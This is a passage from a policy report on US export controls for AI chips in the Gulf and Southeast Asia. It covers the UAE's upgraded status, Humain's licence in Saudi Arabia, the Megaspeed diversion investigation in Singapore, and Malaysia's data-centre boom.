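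Others doubted that the data centres would be secure. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not prove that the UAE could protect a data centre. This objection is the hardest to answer from the published rules, because the July notice contains nothing comparable to the diffusion rule's security conditions for national companies. G42 has its own procedures, and the agreement between the governments may require more, but outsiders cannot check either. BIS has since also dropped its control on the export of model weights, so the security of an American model stored in Abu Dhabi depends largely on the company that put it there.

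Some members of Congress objected to financial ties between Tahnoon and Trump. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said, "It smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme." In 2025 MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, used a digital currency issued by a Trump family company for a $2 billion investment. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Kamlager-Dove voiced only a suspicion, and the war would be enough to explain the timing. But the suspicion is unlikely to go away, because BIS promised MGX favourable treatment by name in the notice and issued the rule without first asking for public comment.

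Defenders of the change argue that the United States keeps control over the chips after they are exported. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism inaccurate and said the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 credited the decision to years of engagement with several US administrations.

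Several facts support this argument. Eight of the ten companies on the list are American. OpenAI and Oracle will run Stargate UAE, and the chips remain subject to US export law after delivery, including when they change hands inside the UAE. BIS can let G42's approval lapse in April, which would stop its licence-free purchases before most of the campus is built. The threat of doing so is stronger than anything Washington could do about chips already installed.

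The same facts limit how much sovereignty the UAE gains. The campus will stand on Emirati land and use Emirati power, but American companies will run its first gigawatt and supply its chips. If G42 meets its deadline, the landlord will also be an American company, directly subject to US courts and regulators. The UAE has obtained far more computing power than any other small state in this report, partly by agreeing that the company meant to own it would stop being Emirati.

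## Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar are still in Country Group D:4, the missile-technology list that the UAE left in July 2026. Every buyer of AI chips in either country therefore needs a US licence, including the two governments and any American company building there. Saudi Arabia has obtained one large authorisation, for the state company Humain. Qatar has so far been more prominent as an investor in AI than as a buyer of chips.

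### Humain

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025, just before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, backs the company. Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power and sells its own products, including an Arabic language model and a chat service. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain wants to supply 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2034.

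On 1 November 2026 Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported that Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, had bought 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $5.3 billion. Humain is also preparing to sell shares to the public, but according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) it has not settled a date or an amount.

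The table lists Humain's main announcements.

| Date | Partner | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nvidia | 18,000 GB300s first, then up to 500 megawatts over several years |
| May 2025 | AMD | $10 billion of joint investment in data centres |
| May 2025 | Amazon | An "AI Zone" costing about $5 billion |
| October 2025 | Qualcomm | 200 megawatts of systems for running models, from 2026 |
| November 2025 | Nvidia and Amazon | 150,000 Nvidia chips for the AI Zone |
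| November 2025 | xAI | A 500-megawatt data centre with Nvidia chips |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | 600,000 chips in all |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | About 27,000 chips, using up to 84 megawatts |

These plans probably overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. The chips for Amazon and xAI, for example, may be part of the 600,000.

Even the 600,000 chips would cost far more than Humain can afford on its own. Epoch AI's estimate for the first part of Stargate UAE comes to about $113,000 for each GB300, including the building. At that price, 600,000 would cost about $68 billion, or thirteen times Humain's implied value. The company is raising much smaller amounts, such as through the deals reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Most of the money would have to come from the Saudi state, lenders or the American companies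 that want to use the chips.

### What is running

In August 2025 Humain planned to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025). Each would start with up to 100 megawatts.

On 31 August 2026, two months after that quarter ended, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that systems built on AMD's MI355X chip were working in Saudi Arabia. The systems already served customers there and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The delay was short, but most of Humain's plans depend on Nvidia chips rather than AMD's.

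The Nvidia programme of October 2026 has a first phase in the last quarter of the year and larger deployments from mid-2027. So by late 2026 most of the Nvidia computing power Humain had announced was still to come. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported that Amazon was also close to opening its own cloud region in the kingdom.

### The authorisation of November 2025

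Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, acknowledged early on that its chip purchases depended on approval from Washington (Capacity, *How Humain plans to use US chips*, 2025). The approval came during the crown prince's visit to the White House. On 18 November 2025 the two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The White House described it as giving the kingdom access to American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence, but did not include a number of chips in that description.

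A day later, the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the authorisation covered about one in seventeen of them.

At the ratio of power to chips in Humain's October programme, 35,000 GB300s need about 110 megawatts, a little over half of the initial capacity planned for Riyadh and Dammam. If all 27,000 chips in that programme are GB300s, they will use 77 per cent of the authorisation. The same number of newer-generation chips would use more, because the limit is set in GB300 equivalents, and AMD's chips may also count towards it. Humain may hold other licences, as BIS does not normally publish individual ones.

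The department made its approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance. It did not publish the requirements, and BIS was still discussing them with Humain when the department announced the approval. The diffusion rule had set out detailed conditions for national companies, including requirements for server-room windows.

In a 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman wanted the government to publish the requirements and set a timetable for deliveries. Chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so a data centre that waits six months for permission loses part of what it paid for. Soliman supports the sales, but publishing the requirements would also help sceptics, since nobody outside the two governments and the company can now check whether Humain is meeting its obligations.

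### Selling to Humain and selling to an American company

The BIS rule of November 2026 exempts American companies only in the five countries it names, and July's list of approved companies covers only the UAE. An American buyer in Riyadh therefore needs a licence, as Humain does.

For example, if Amazon wants 10,000 GB300s in Abu Dhabi, its supplier can ship them without a licence. The supplier can also ship them to Johor, Malaysia, but has to file reports. Amazon needs a licence for the same chips in Riyadh, although it has the same owners and would run them in the same way.

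Humain, a Saudi company, could receive 10,000 GB300s in Riyadh under its existing authorisation, as long as it has not used up its allowance and meets the conditions. In that respect it is ahead of an American company that has not yet applied. BIS would probably approve an American company more readily, because it can inspect and penalise the parent company in the United States, but it has not published a more lenient standard for American applicants in Saudi Arabia.

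It therefore matters who owns the chips in the AI Zone, because the 150,000 planned there are more than four times Humain's authorisation. If Amazon owns them, it can presumably apply in its own name without using Humain's authorisation. If Humain owns them and rents them to Amazon, BIS would have to authorise far more chips for Humain.

Humain already plans to rent 50 of the 84 megawatts in the October programme to an American customer that it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is about 16,000 of the 27,000 chips, which leaves about 11,000 for everyone else. An American tenant should reassure BIS about who uses the chips, but it leaves less computing power for Saudi companies and universities.

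The November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese-owned customers applies to Humain and Amazon alike.

### Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has invested heavily in AI companies abroad, taking part in a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic in September 2025. That December its new AI company, Qai, agreed with the Canadian investor Brookfield to set up a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in Qatar and other countries. The telecoms company Ooredoo arranged in 2024 to install Nvidia's chips in its data centres in Qatar and elsewhere in the region.

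Qatar faces the same licence requirements as Saudi Arabia but has no comparable authorisation. The Commerce Department's statement of November 2025 named no Qatari company, and Qatar has no published list of approved buyers like the UAE's. If Qai and Brookfield spent half of their $20 billion in Qatar, that would buy about 88,000 GB300s at Epoch AI's estimated cost. This is two and a half times the number Washington authorised for Humain, so the project would need a large approval.

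American cloud companies also need a licence to install AI chips in Kuwait and Bahrain, because both countries are in Country Group D:4. Microsoft announced plans for a cloud region in Kuwait in March 2025, and Amazon has run one in Bahrain since 2019.

### Why the UAE got more

The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024) described options for American chip exports to the region, from permissive to restrictive. By late 2026 Washington was using several of them at once in neighbouring countries.

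In its Federal Register notice, BIS gave its reasons for raising the UAE's status but not for leaving Saudi Arabia and Qatar in D:4, so any explanation of the difference involves some inference. An explanation also has to fit what happened in November 2025, when the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 received the same allowance on the same day, under the same stated conditions. The gap in their published US permissions opened over the next eight months.

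Military cooperation is the best-documented explanation for the UAE's upgrade. The notice cites the UAE's role in the war with Iran. Reuters made the same connection, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, added that the change would bring revenue to American technology firms. The timing also fits, since the war fell between the equal allowances and the upgrade.

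But military ties in general cannot explain the difference. Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East, and Saudi Arabia also hosts American forces. Trump announced in November 2025 that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally, a status Qatar has had since 2022. If the war was decisive, it was because of something the UAE did during it.

The notice also cites the UAE's **investment in the United States**, which it values at more than $1 trillion. This distinguishes the UAE from Saudi Arabia and Qatar less than it seems to, because both have also promised large investments. In November 2025 the crown prince raised Saudi Arabia's pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, and Qatar's fund has promised $500 billion over ten years. BIS may give more weight to money already spent than to these promises, but the notice does not compare promised and spent money.

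Analysts might cite ties with China as an explanation, because G42 gave up its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment to get American chips. Saudi Arabia has kept more of its links with China. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. An Aramco venture fund invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024, and BIS put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Aramco now owns almost half of Humain.

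None of this prevented the authorisation of November 2025, and the July notice does not mention Saudi links with China. Humain's most striking Chinese connection came in September 2026, too late to have caused the gap, when it presented humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax (TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026)).

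Buying a model from China does not require sending American chips there, so it is not diversion. But it weakens one argument for selling to the Gulf. Soliman's memo defends the sales partly because they would keep the region on American technology, yet a company with an American authorisation chose a Chinese developer for work in its own language. If MiniMax trained such a model on Saudi machines today, the remote-access limit could apply. The purchase could make BIS more cautious about Humain's next application, though that is a guess.

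Timing also favoured the UAE. G42 was negotiating with Washington in 2023, before Humain existed, and the American and Emirati governments agreed their AI framework six months before the Saudi partnership. The July notice presents the licence-free sales as consistent with that framework. The dates are documented, but it is an inference that Saudi Arabia is simply at an earlier stage of the same process. The equal allowances of November 2025 count against that inference, because Humain had caught up by then.

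Company ownership may matter as much as any of these. BIS expects G42 to become an American company by April 2027. Humain has moved the other way by selling 49 per cent to Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A public share sale could bring in American investors, but the kingdom would have to give up control of its national AI company to match what the UAE has reportedly offered. Ownership cannot explain everything, since Amazon needs a licence in Riyadh but not in Abu Dhabi.

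### The upheaval at Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has dealt personally with Gulf leaders and appeared with the Saudi crown prince in Washington in November 2025.

Soliman told Hancock that existing deals were safe because they rest on agreements between governments, but would lose momentum without Huang. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, check more carefully how customers use its chips and announce fewer new deals. Both views suggest that the roughly 27,000 chips of the October programme are fairly secure. The rest of the 600,000 look less secure, because Humain still needs licences for most of them and probably needs firm contracts too.

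Washington's reaction to the scandal matters more to Saudi Arabia than Nvidia's. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) presented the November rule as the first policy response. The administration had been drafting a rule on remote access since at least August, so the scandal can only have hastened it or changed its details. The rule did not change the Saudi and Qatari licence requirements.

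Congress could go further. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, both called for new chip controls after the news broke, and supporters want to attach several bills to the annual defence act. One of them, the Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported AI chips to be able to report their location. Humain could probably accept this requirement, and it might make licences easier to get, because BIS could then check that the chips were still in Riyadh or Dammam.

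Slower deliveries from Nvidia would also give Humain more reason to buy from AMD and Qualcomm. AMD's systems are already running in Saudi Arabia, but Humain needs a US licence for those chips too.

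## Singapore

In November 2026, BIS named Singapore as one of five countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. In July it had put the UAE in the group for its closest partners, although Singapore has worked closely with the American military for much longer than the UAE has. American ships and aircraft use Singapore's bases under a 1990 agreement, and a 2005 agreement calls it a "major security cooperation partner". Until 19 November 2026, BIS had never enforced a licence requirement on ordinary sales of AI chips to Singaporean buyers.

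### Billed to Singapore, used elsewhere

Nvidia's accounts made people suspicious of Singapore. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to the country, but only about 1 per cent of its chips stayed there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). At those shares, Nvidia's revenue of $46.7 billion in the quarter to July 2025 would include about $10.3 billion invoiced to Singapore, of which perhaps $470 million was for chips that stayed there.

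The gap arises because Nvidia recorded each sale under the country on the invoice. Many multinational companies buy through subsidiaries in Singapore because it has low taxes, large banks and many trade and tax treaties.

Suppose the Singaporean subsidiary of an American cloud company orders 10,000 GB300s for a data centre in Texas. A manufacturer in Taiwan builds the servers and ships them across the Pacific. Nvidia sends the invoice to Singapore and counts the revenue there, although the chips never pass through the country. The sale doesn't need a licence for export to Singapore, because the licence requirement depends on where the chips go.

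Most AI chips billed to Singapore seem to be delivered elsewhere. Nvidia's finance chief said in August 2025 that American customers accounted for more than 99 per cent of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

Nvidia's 22 per cent figure for Singapore is a poor measure of diversion. A buyer who wants to hide where chips are going can order finished servers from a maker such as Dell or Supermicro. Nvidia would then probably record the sale under the server maker's address, which may not be in Singapore. Smuggling through Singapore could therefore grow without changing the figure.

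The 1 per cent is larger than it sounds. At CSIS's price of about $25,000 for an H100, one quarter's chips would come to:

470,000,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 19,000 H100s

At that rate, Singapore would have used up its three-year quota of 50,000 H100s under the diffusion rule in about eight months. In practice, the quota would have lasted longer, because American cloud companies buy some of these chips and the rule gave them a separate way to import chips outside the quota.

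### The answer to the second tier

The diffusion rule put Singapore in the second tier in January 2025, with Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Unlike the European Commission, the Singaporean government did not protest. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February that deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and that most went to large companies and the government. He said Singapore enforces multilateral export controls. It has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but expects companies to take them into account.

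In early May 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that tariff talks with Washington also covered Singapore's continued access to advanced AI chips. BIS abandoned the tiers a few days later.

The government has kept to Tan's position ever since. Singapore trades heavily with both the United States and China, and if it enforced American controls it would find it harder to refuse when Beijing asked for the same. A drawback is that Singaporean police cannot charge a company simply for breaking American export law.

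### The server cases

On 27 February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation over purchases of servers. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said days later that the servers in the cases were worth about $390 million. They had come from Dell and Supermicro, and Singapore-based companies had sent them on to Malaysia. Shanmugam did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

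The fraud charges are possible because American suppliers ask their customers who will use the equipment. Suppliers ask because of US export law, but a buyer who lies to get the goods commits fraud under Singaporean law. A company that told its supplier the truth and then broke American rules might therefore have committed no crime in Singapore.

Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including this kind of fraud, which carry up to 20 years in prison. These totals come from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), which reports no verdicts.

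### Megaspeed

The largest case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips for data centres in the region, including in Malaysia, and rents out computing power. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. That November a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner.

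Megaspeed grew very quickly. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate that its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. At CSIS's price per chip, that would buy about 184,000 H100s. The true number is probably much lower, because the total includes other equipment and newer chips cost more, but even a third of 184,000 would exceed the diffusion rule's quota for a whole country.

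Sending restricted chips on to China without a licence breaks US law, but renting computing power to Chinese companies was generally thought to be legal until November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The American and Singaporean governments investigated the company separately. The table draws on the Ministry of Home Affairs and a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026).

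| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open their own investigation into several companies |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its sales records | |
| June 2025 | BIS officers inspect Megaspeed; Justice Department later leads a criminal investigation | Police interview its chief executive, Alice Huang, and take her passport |
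| From July 2025 | | Officials repeatedly ask Washington for help with Supermicro |
| February 2026 | | Police give Huang a warning and bar her from returning |
| November 2026 | BIS blacklists Megaspeed and six other companies | Investigation into Megaspeed and six people continues |

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for the records.

According to the Singaporean ministry, companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without putting them on the Singaporean market. Police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations in Singapore. They cannot determine this from Singaporean records alone, so they asked the United States and the countries that received the servers for information.

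The two governments differ over how well they cooperated. According to the American statement, BIS agents carried out the June inspection with Singaporean law enforcement. The ministry says Singapore first learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed that day, months after both sides had begun investigating. It also says that Supermicro, an American company, gave police only limited cooperation, and that the Justice Department and the FBI gave limited help despite repeated requests. If this is accurate, part of the delay came from the American side.

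In February 2026 Singaporean police concluded that they had too little evidence to show Huang had committed offences over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. Police did not investigate her for espionage. She left the day they returned her passport, and none of the six people still under investigation has been in Singapore since the case began.

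The case drew worldwide attention on 8 November 2026, when news broke of a personal relationship between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

### The blacklisting

On 23 November BIS moved to add seven companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Three are in Singapore: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Three of the other companies are in Malaysia and one is in Thailand.

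Anyone sending these companies goods covered by US export law now needs a licence, which BIS will presumptively refuse. For Megaspeed, this is much broader than Nvidia's refusal to sell, because it also covers spare parts and equipment from other suppliers. Apex already needed a licence for AI chips because of its Chinese parent, so the change mainly affects its access to other goods.

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason for the listing as a "significant risk" that the companies are or will be involved in diversion, and points out that BIS does not say in the rule that a diversion took place. The Justice Department has said it will act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but it announced no charges against Megaspeed in that statement.

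### Nvidia's list of buyers

Nvidia had tightened its own checks well before BIS acted. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had removed more than half of the Asian customers it had previously cleared to buy advanced chips. *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) describes a new internal "white list" meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also checked customers more closely in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

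Japan was in the first tier and is not on BIS's new list, so Nvidia's judgement of risk differs from Washington's. A company that Nvidia drops from its own list is in a weaker position than one that BIS turns down, because BIS publishes its rules and has an appeals process, while Nvidia does not have to explain its decision.

On 26 November, a week after BIS's rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly went further than the rule and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Dell and Supermicro told their customers about the halt. It was unclear whether it would be temporary, so buyers in Singapore may have to wait for Nvidia as well as BIS.

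### Why BIS named Singapore

BIS has not published its evidence about Singapore, but the Megaspeed case somewhat supports its view. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, became a very large buyer of Nvidia hardware within three years, and two governments suspect that it or companies linked to it hid where equipment was going. Its ownership was also hard to trace. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm there.

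The case supports controls on Malaysia more directly than controls on Singapore. The servers that police are tracing went to Malaysia, so a licence requirement for Malaysia would have covered them whether or not BIS had named Singapore. The requirement for Singapore covers only chips that stay in the country, which Singaporean officials can find most easily. A Singapore company can still order AI chips for delivery to India without a licence if it has no Chinese parent and the chips will not serve large Chinese customers.

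The timing was probably political. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had postponed adding Singapore several times until his department was criticised. If the report is right, officials had considered the step before the scandal at Nvidia, and the scandal removed the reason to wait.

### "Trusted access"

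Within hours of the announcement, Singapore's digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). They did not call the rule unfair or ask Washington to withdraw it in the statement.

"Trusted access" means that legitimate companies in Singapore should keep getting American chips. This fits BIS's stated aim of having the world adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". Singapore is arguing about which buyers are legitimate, not whether the United States should restrict exports at all.

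Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, made Singapore's case in San Francisco and directly to US officials, including Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state. She pointed out that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that she also mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have all expanded there. Asked whether the Megaspeed case had damaged relations, she said people should look at the whole relationship and not one part of it at one moment.

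On 17 November Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS. According to the ministry, they discussed a shared interest in clear and consistent rules and agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for Singaporean users. The two governments had also agreed to keep talking about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Neither side has published the arrangements. BIS could list approved buyers by name, as it did for the UAE, or give individual companies large authorisations, as it did for Humain.

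Prime Minister Wong expected the rule to have some effect on trade passing through Singapore, but a manageable one. He was more concerned about companies that use chips in the country, and made a more specific offer: if Washington has doubts about one of them, Singapore can help American officials check, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. BIS officers have no police powers abroad, so they depend on this kind of help.

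"We do not enforce America's export controls," Singapore's prime minister said in Canberra on 24 November, but he did not want companies to use Singapore to get round them. Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the two governments are working on a way to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement". Asked whether Washington had done enough to help Singapore's investigators, the prime minister said they had not received all the information they requested.

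The offer is useful to Washington mainly for chips inside Singapore, where inspectors can count the servers in a data centre. Servers that pass through on their way to Malaysia leave behind only declarations, and the prime minister acknowledged that Singapore often does not know where such chips end up. A shared shipment database might help more than inspections, provided that the American side also supplied records.

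Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said on 1 December that Washington was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new rule (*CNA's US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres' (2026)*). He also saw the country as a benchmark for trusted AI data centres, according to Garekar (2026) in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. Helberg works for the State Department, but the Commerce Department decides who needs a licence. Singapore was still on the list two weeks after the rule took effect.

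### Two classes of operator

The rule divides data-centre companies in Singapore by nationality. Suppose several buyers each want 2,000 H100s for a site there.

| Buyer | October 2023 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google or Microsoft | No licence | No licence, but the seller files reports |
| A Singaporean telecoms or cloud company | No licence | Licence, case by case |
| A Japanese or European cloud company | No licence | Licence, case by case |
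| A Singaporean university or government agency | No licence | Licence, case by case |
| The subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |

Garekar calls this a "two-tier operating environment". The American companies can promise a customer a delivery date, subject to Nvidia's own decisions, while a Singaporean competitor must first wait for BIS to decide on a licence it may not get. The local company can lose customers because of the wait, even if BIS eventually grants the licence.

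Singaporean users do not lose access to computing power. A bank in Singapore can still rent any number of GB300s from Microsoft's local data centre, since the limit on remote access covers only customers from embargoed countries and Macau. But it will have fewer local suppliers, and American companies will set the prices and terms. In the long run, Singaporean operators may find it easier to own the buildings and lease them to American cloud companies, as G42 is doing at Stargate UAE.

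Tenants do not qualify for the exemption just because an American company owns the building. Digital Realty, the Texas company that houses Denmark's Gefion, also operates in Singapore. If a Singaporean bank wanted to install its own H100s in a Digital Realty hall, the bank would be the end user and its supplier would probably need a licence. Serene Nah, who runs the company's business in the region, was cautious, saying, "It's still an interim rule" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

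The limit on Chinese customers applies to both American and Singaporean operators. Every large operator will have to find out who ultimately owns its customers, which can be difficult when a company such as Megaspeed changes owners twice in a year. Operators that already have large Chinese-owned customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027.

TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, benefits from the exception for recommender systems. Garekar also names Sea Limited, the owner of the shopping site Shopee, but Sea has its headquarters in Singapore, so the limit on Chinese customers should not affect it. Sea does need a licence for any AI chips it buys for its own use there.

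### Public machines

The Singaporean state owns little AI computing power of its own. The National Supercomputing Centre's main AI machine, ASPIRE 2A+, has 320 H100s:

320 × 15,800 ≈ 5.1 million TPP

That is about a fifth of Gefion when it opened. The machine is used by researchers and could not replace the commercial data centres that most companies depend on. In 2024 the government promised the centre S$270 million, part of it for a successor to its existing systems. The 2025 budget provided up to S$150 million to help companies use AI through large cloud providers, most of which are American. Limited land and electricity make a very large public machine harder to build in Singapore than in Norway or the Gulf.

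The November rule slows expansion but has not visibly changed these plans. Singapore's ministers spoke that month about companies' access to chips and did not announce a larger public supercomputer. But because the supercomputing centre is not American, its supplier now needs a licence to deliver even one server.

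## Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia

The servers that Singaporean police are trying to trace went on to Malaysia. The November 2026 BIS rule applies the same licence requirement to Singapore and Malaysia, but Malaysia has more at stake. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for more than a third of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, and many of the centres serve Chinese companies that rent chips US law stops them from importing. Thailand and Indonesia have smaller data centre industries with some of the same customers.

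### Malaysia's data-centre boom

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is the main data centre hub. Singapore restricted new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of the power and land they used, and developers moved to Johor, where both were cheaper.

The table shows how fast approvals grew. The figures for 2021 and the first half of 2026 come from Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The figures for the first nine months of 2026 come from Mustaffa (2026), *Sudden chill amid a boom*. The third row is the difference between the two 2026 totals.

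| Period | Approved data-centre and cloud investment | Share of all approved investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RM1.25 billion | 0.4% |
| January to June 2026 | RM95.8 billion | 43.9% |
| July to September 2026 | RM27.7 billion | about 21% |
| January to September 2026 | RM123.5 billion (about $29 billion) | 35.2% |

Approvals had therefore slowed sharply before BIS announced its rule. One quarter is weak evidence, because a few large projects can move the total, but the slowdown is a reason not to attribute all later changes to US policy. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

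An approval also records only what a company intends to build. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, which press reports often describe as existing data centres, but only 55 are operating, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*. Johari Abdul Ghani, the investment, trade and industry minister, put the maximum power demand of all 117 at about 23,500 megawatts, more than peninsular Malaysia's 2024 peak demand of roughly 20,000 megawatts. Much of this capacity would probably never have been built, whatever the American rules were.

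American companies are the largest foreign investors in Malaysia, with about RM60 billion of approved investment across all industries in the first nine months of 2026. Chinese and Singaporean companies followed with about RM38 billion each.

### How much of it serves Chinese companies

Malaysia's data centres have a capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts, and people in the industry told Teoh that about half of it serves the Chinese market. Nobody can check this estimate against official data, because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users.

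Nvidia collects some of this information privately by requiring its cloud partners to give it some details about their customers. It also requires them to keep Chinese business below 49 per cent of the services they offer. This cap is loose, because if every partner came close to it, Chinese customers would still take almost half of the total, which is about the industry's estimate of their share.

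The November rule sets a far lower limit, but per customer. Epoch AI's figures for Stargate UAE imply about 3 kilowatts for each GB300, including cooling, so the roughly 200 GB300s that a Chinese company can rent at one site without a US licence use:

200 × 3 = 600 kilowatts

Half of Malaysia's capacity is about 700,000 kilowatts. Even a hundred Chinese customers, each just under the limit at a different site, would use less than a tenth of that.

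Not all of the 700 megawatts is at risk. Some of it runs ordinary cloud services on processors that BIS does not control, and some runs social media and online shops, whose recommendation software BIS exempted. Industry sources told Mustaffa that centres with established customers and a broad range of services would be less affected. The centres most at risk are those built to train and run Chinese AI models, and there is no public count of them.

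Some operators have also signed up for electricity to serve Chinese demand that does not exist yet. A Shanghai-based manager who used to run a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators contract early for large amounts of electricity to fix the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. The expected profit can exceed the penalty for not using the power. If so, some operators now hold contracts for electricity that their intended customers cannot use without BIS's permission.

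### From the second tier to the export permit

The diffusion rule of January 2025 gave Malaysia the same quota as other second-tier countries, about 50,000 H100s or 13,000 GB300s over three years. At 3 kilowatts each, those GB300s would have used about 40 megawatts. CSIS expected Malaysia to have about 3,500 megawatts of data centres by 2027. American cloud companies could have brought in more chips under their own limits, so the quota would have hurt Malaysian operators most.

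Malaysia responded mainly by promising to prevent smuggling. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips and make sure servers reached their intended data centres. He set up a task force with the digital ministry to tighten the rules.

BIS abandoned the quotas in May 2025, but in early July Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July the Malaysian trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving American high-performance AI chips through the country needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice. The ministry imposed these requirements under a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's list of sensitive items.

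In Malaysia, sending the chips out of the country without a permit is an offence in itself, whereas police in Singapore have to show that a buyer lied to its supplier.

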